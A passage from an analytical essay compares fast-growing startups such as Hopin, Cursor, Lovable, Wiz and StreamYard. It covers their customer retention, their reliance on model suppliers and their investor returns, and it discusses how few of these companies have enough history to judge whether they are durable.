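Customer retention probably also contributed to the companies' different outcomes, but the evidence is thin. At Hopin, former employees noticed retention falling before outsiders saw any decline. Wiz, Cursor and Lovable haven't published comparable figures. Wiz's growth from $100 million to more than $1 billion suggests that most of its customers stayed, because it's hard to replace many lost customers at that size. Lovable's revenue is still growing so fast that it could be losing many customers without the total falling.

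Jasper and Cursor each relied on models from a supplier that later competed with them. This hurt Jasper, but Cursor had more time and money to respond, and by 2026 it had its own models and a partner with computing power. Lovable uses models from several suppliers and adapts openly available ones, which should make it harder for any one supplier to put pressure on it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can still sell their own app builders to Lovable's customers.

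A second product can keep a company alive when the first one fails, as StreamYard did for Hopin. StreamYard's revenue rose from about $40 million when Hopin bought it to about $70 million in 2024, when it provided about 95% of the company's revenue. For a while, its sales also hid the decline of the events product by partly making up for the lost revenue. An investor should therefore ask for revenue by product, and for revenue from the products the company already owned a year earlier.

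Lovable's newer tools serve its existing customers, so they may help it retain customers more than StreamYard helped Hopin. But if those customers stop building apps, they probably won't need the tools either.

These explanations fit the cases partly because the outcomes are already known. With about a dozen companies, an analyst can easily find a difference that seems to explain each result. If lockdowns had continued for five years, people might now cite the same facts about Hopin to show the value of moving early. Former employees blame poor management for some of Hopin's problems, and a better product might have kept more customers even as demand fell.

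### A good return can come from a weak business

Investors can profit by selling their shares for more than they paid, even if the company doesn't become a durable business. Those who bought Cursor shares at the $2.6 billion valuation had about 23 times their money when SpaceX took over the company, before allowing for dilution. Those who bought at $29.3 billion in November 2025 had about twice their money nine months later. Cursor's gross margin had only just turned positive in the spring before the takeover.

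Hopin's founder also made a lot of money from a company that failed. So did the founders of StreamYard, who sold it to Hopin for $250 million near the top of the market. The investors who paid the highest prices did worse, but the right to get their money back before other shareholders, or to vote for its return, limited their losses. Axios reported that investors from the Series B onward could expect to recover around half of their money.

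StreamYard, by contrast, was roughly breaking even in 2024 on $70 million of growing revenue. The Pragmatic Engineer's sources thought it could easily become profitable, so it could be a durable business. But the newsletter guessed that Bending Spoons paid close to $200 million for it, less than Hopin had paid three years earlier. Bending Spoons planned to let go of all of the roughly 80 people who worked on it. StreamYard's founders had offered to buy it back and run it independently. The newsletter assumes that the board chose the higher bid because investors wanted to recover as much as possible of the large sum they had put in.

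Groupon has outlasted most companies that started in 2008, but its revenue fell from a peak above $3 billion to $493 million in 2024, partly because it decided to stop selling goods itself. Investors who paid the listing price in 2011 lost most of their money.

The price an investor pays can matter more than how fast the company grew. Airtable, which makes database software, was founded in 2012 and grew far more slowly than Hopin. Investors valued it at $11 billion in December 2021, at the top of the same boom, and it later agreed to sell to Bending Spoons for $1.285 billion in cash, according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

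### How many cases are old enough to judge?

Only Groupon and Slack clearly have five years of history after reaching $100 million. Slack spent the last part of that period preparing to join Salesforce and was still losing money when it was sold. Deel and Wiz reached $100 million in 2022. Of the older companies, Deel has the best claim to be a durable, still independent business because it says it is profitable, though it doesn't publish full accounts.

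The AI companies have had much less time. Anthropic passed $100 million about three years ago, Cursor and Lovable less than two years ago, and Sierra and Legora within about the past year. Most of their customers have renewed a yearly contract once or not at all. The companies have also sold only into a fast-growing market, so none has had to keep its customers through a long fall in AI spending.

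Results varied widely in a larger group of fast-growing European companies. In 2024, The Pragmatic Engineer checked on those whose valuations had risen fastest by 2020. The payments company Revolut, the ride-hailing company Bolt, the delivery service Wolt and Spotify were worth more than in 2020, while Hopin was worth nothing and the online car dealer Cazoo was close to bankruptcy. Because the list ranks companies by valuation rather than revenue, it shows only how well investors' early enthusiasm held up.

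Large companies tend to buy the startups that grew fastest, so researchers may never learn what became of many of the companies they most need to follow. Cursor's results are now part of SpaceX's AI division. In the second quarter of 2026, before the purchase closed, the division had revenue of $2.56 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. SpaceX has published no forecast of what Cursor will add. If the division's losses shrink, outsiders won't know whether Cursor's customers stayed, its models became cheaper to run, or another part of the division improved. Wiz's results are similarly hard to separate from the rest of Google's.
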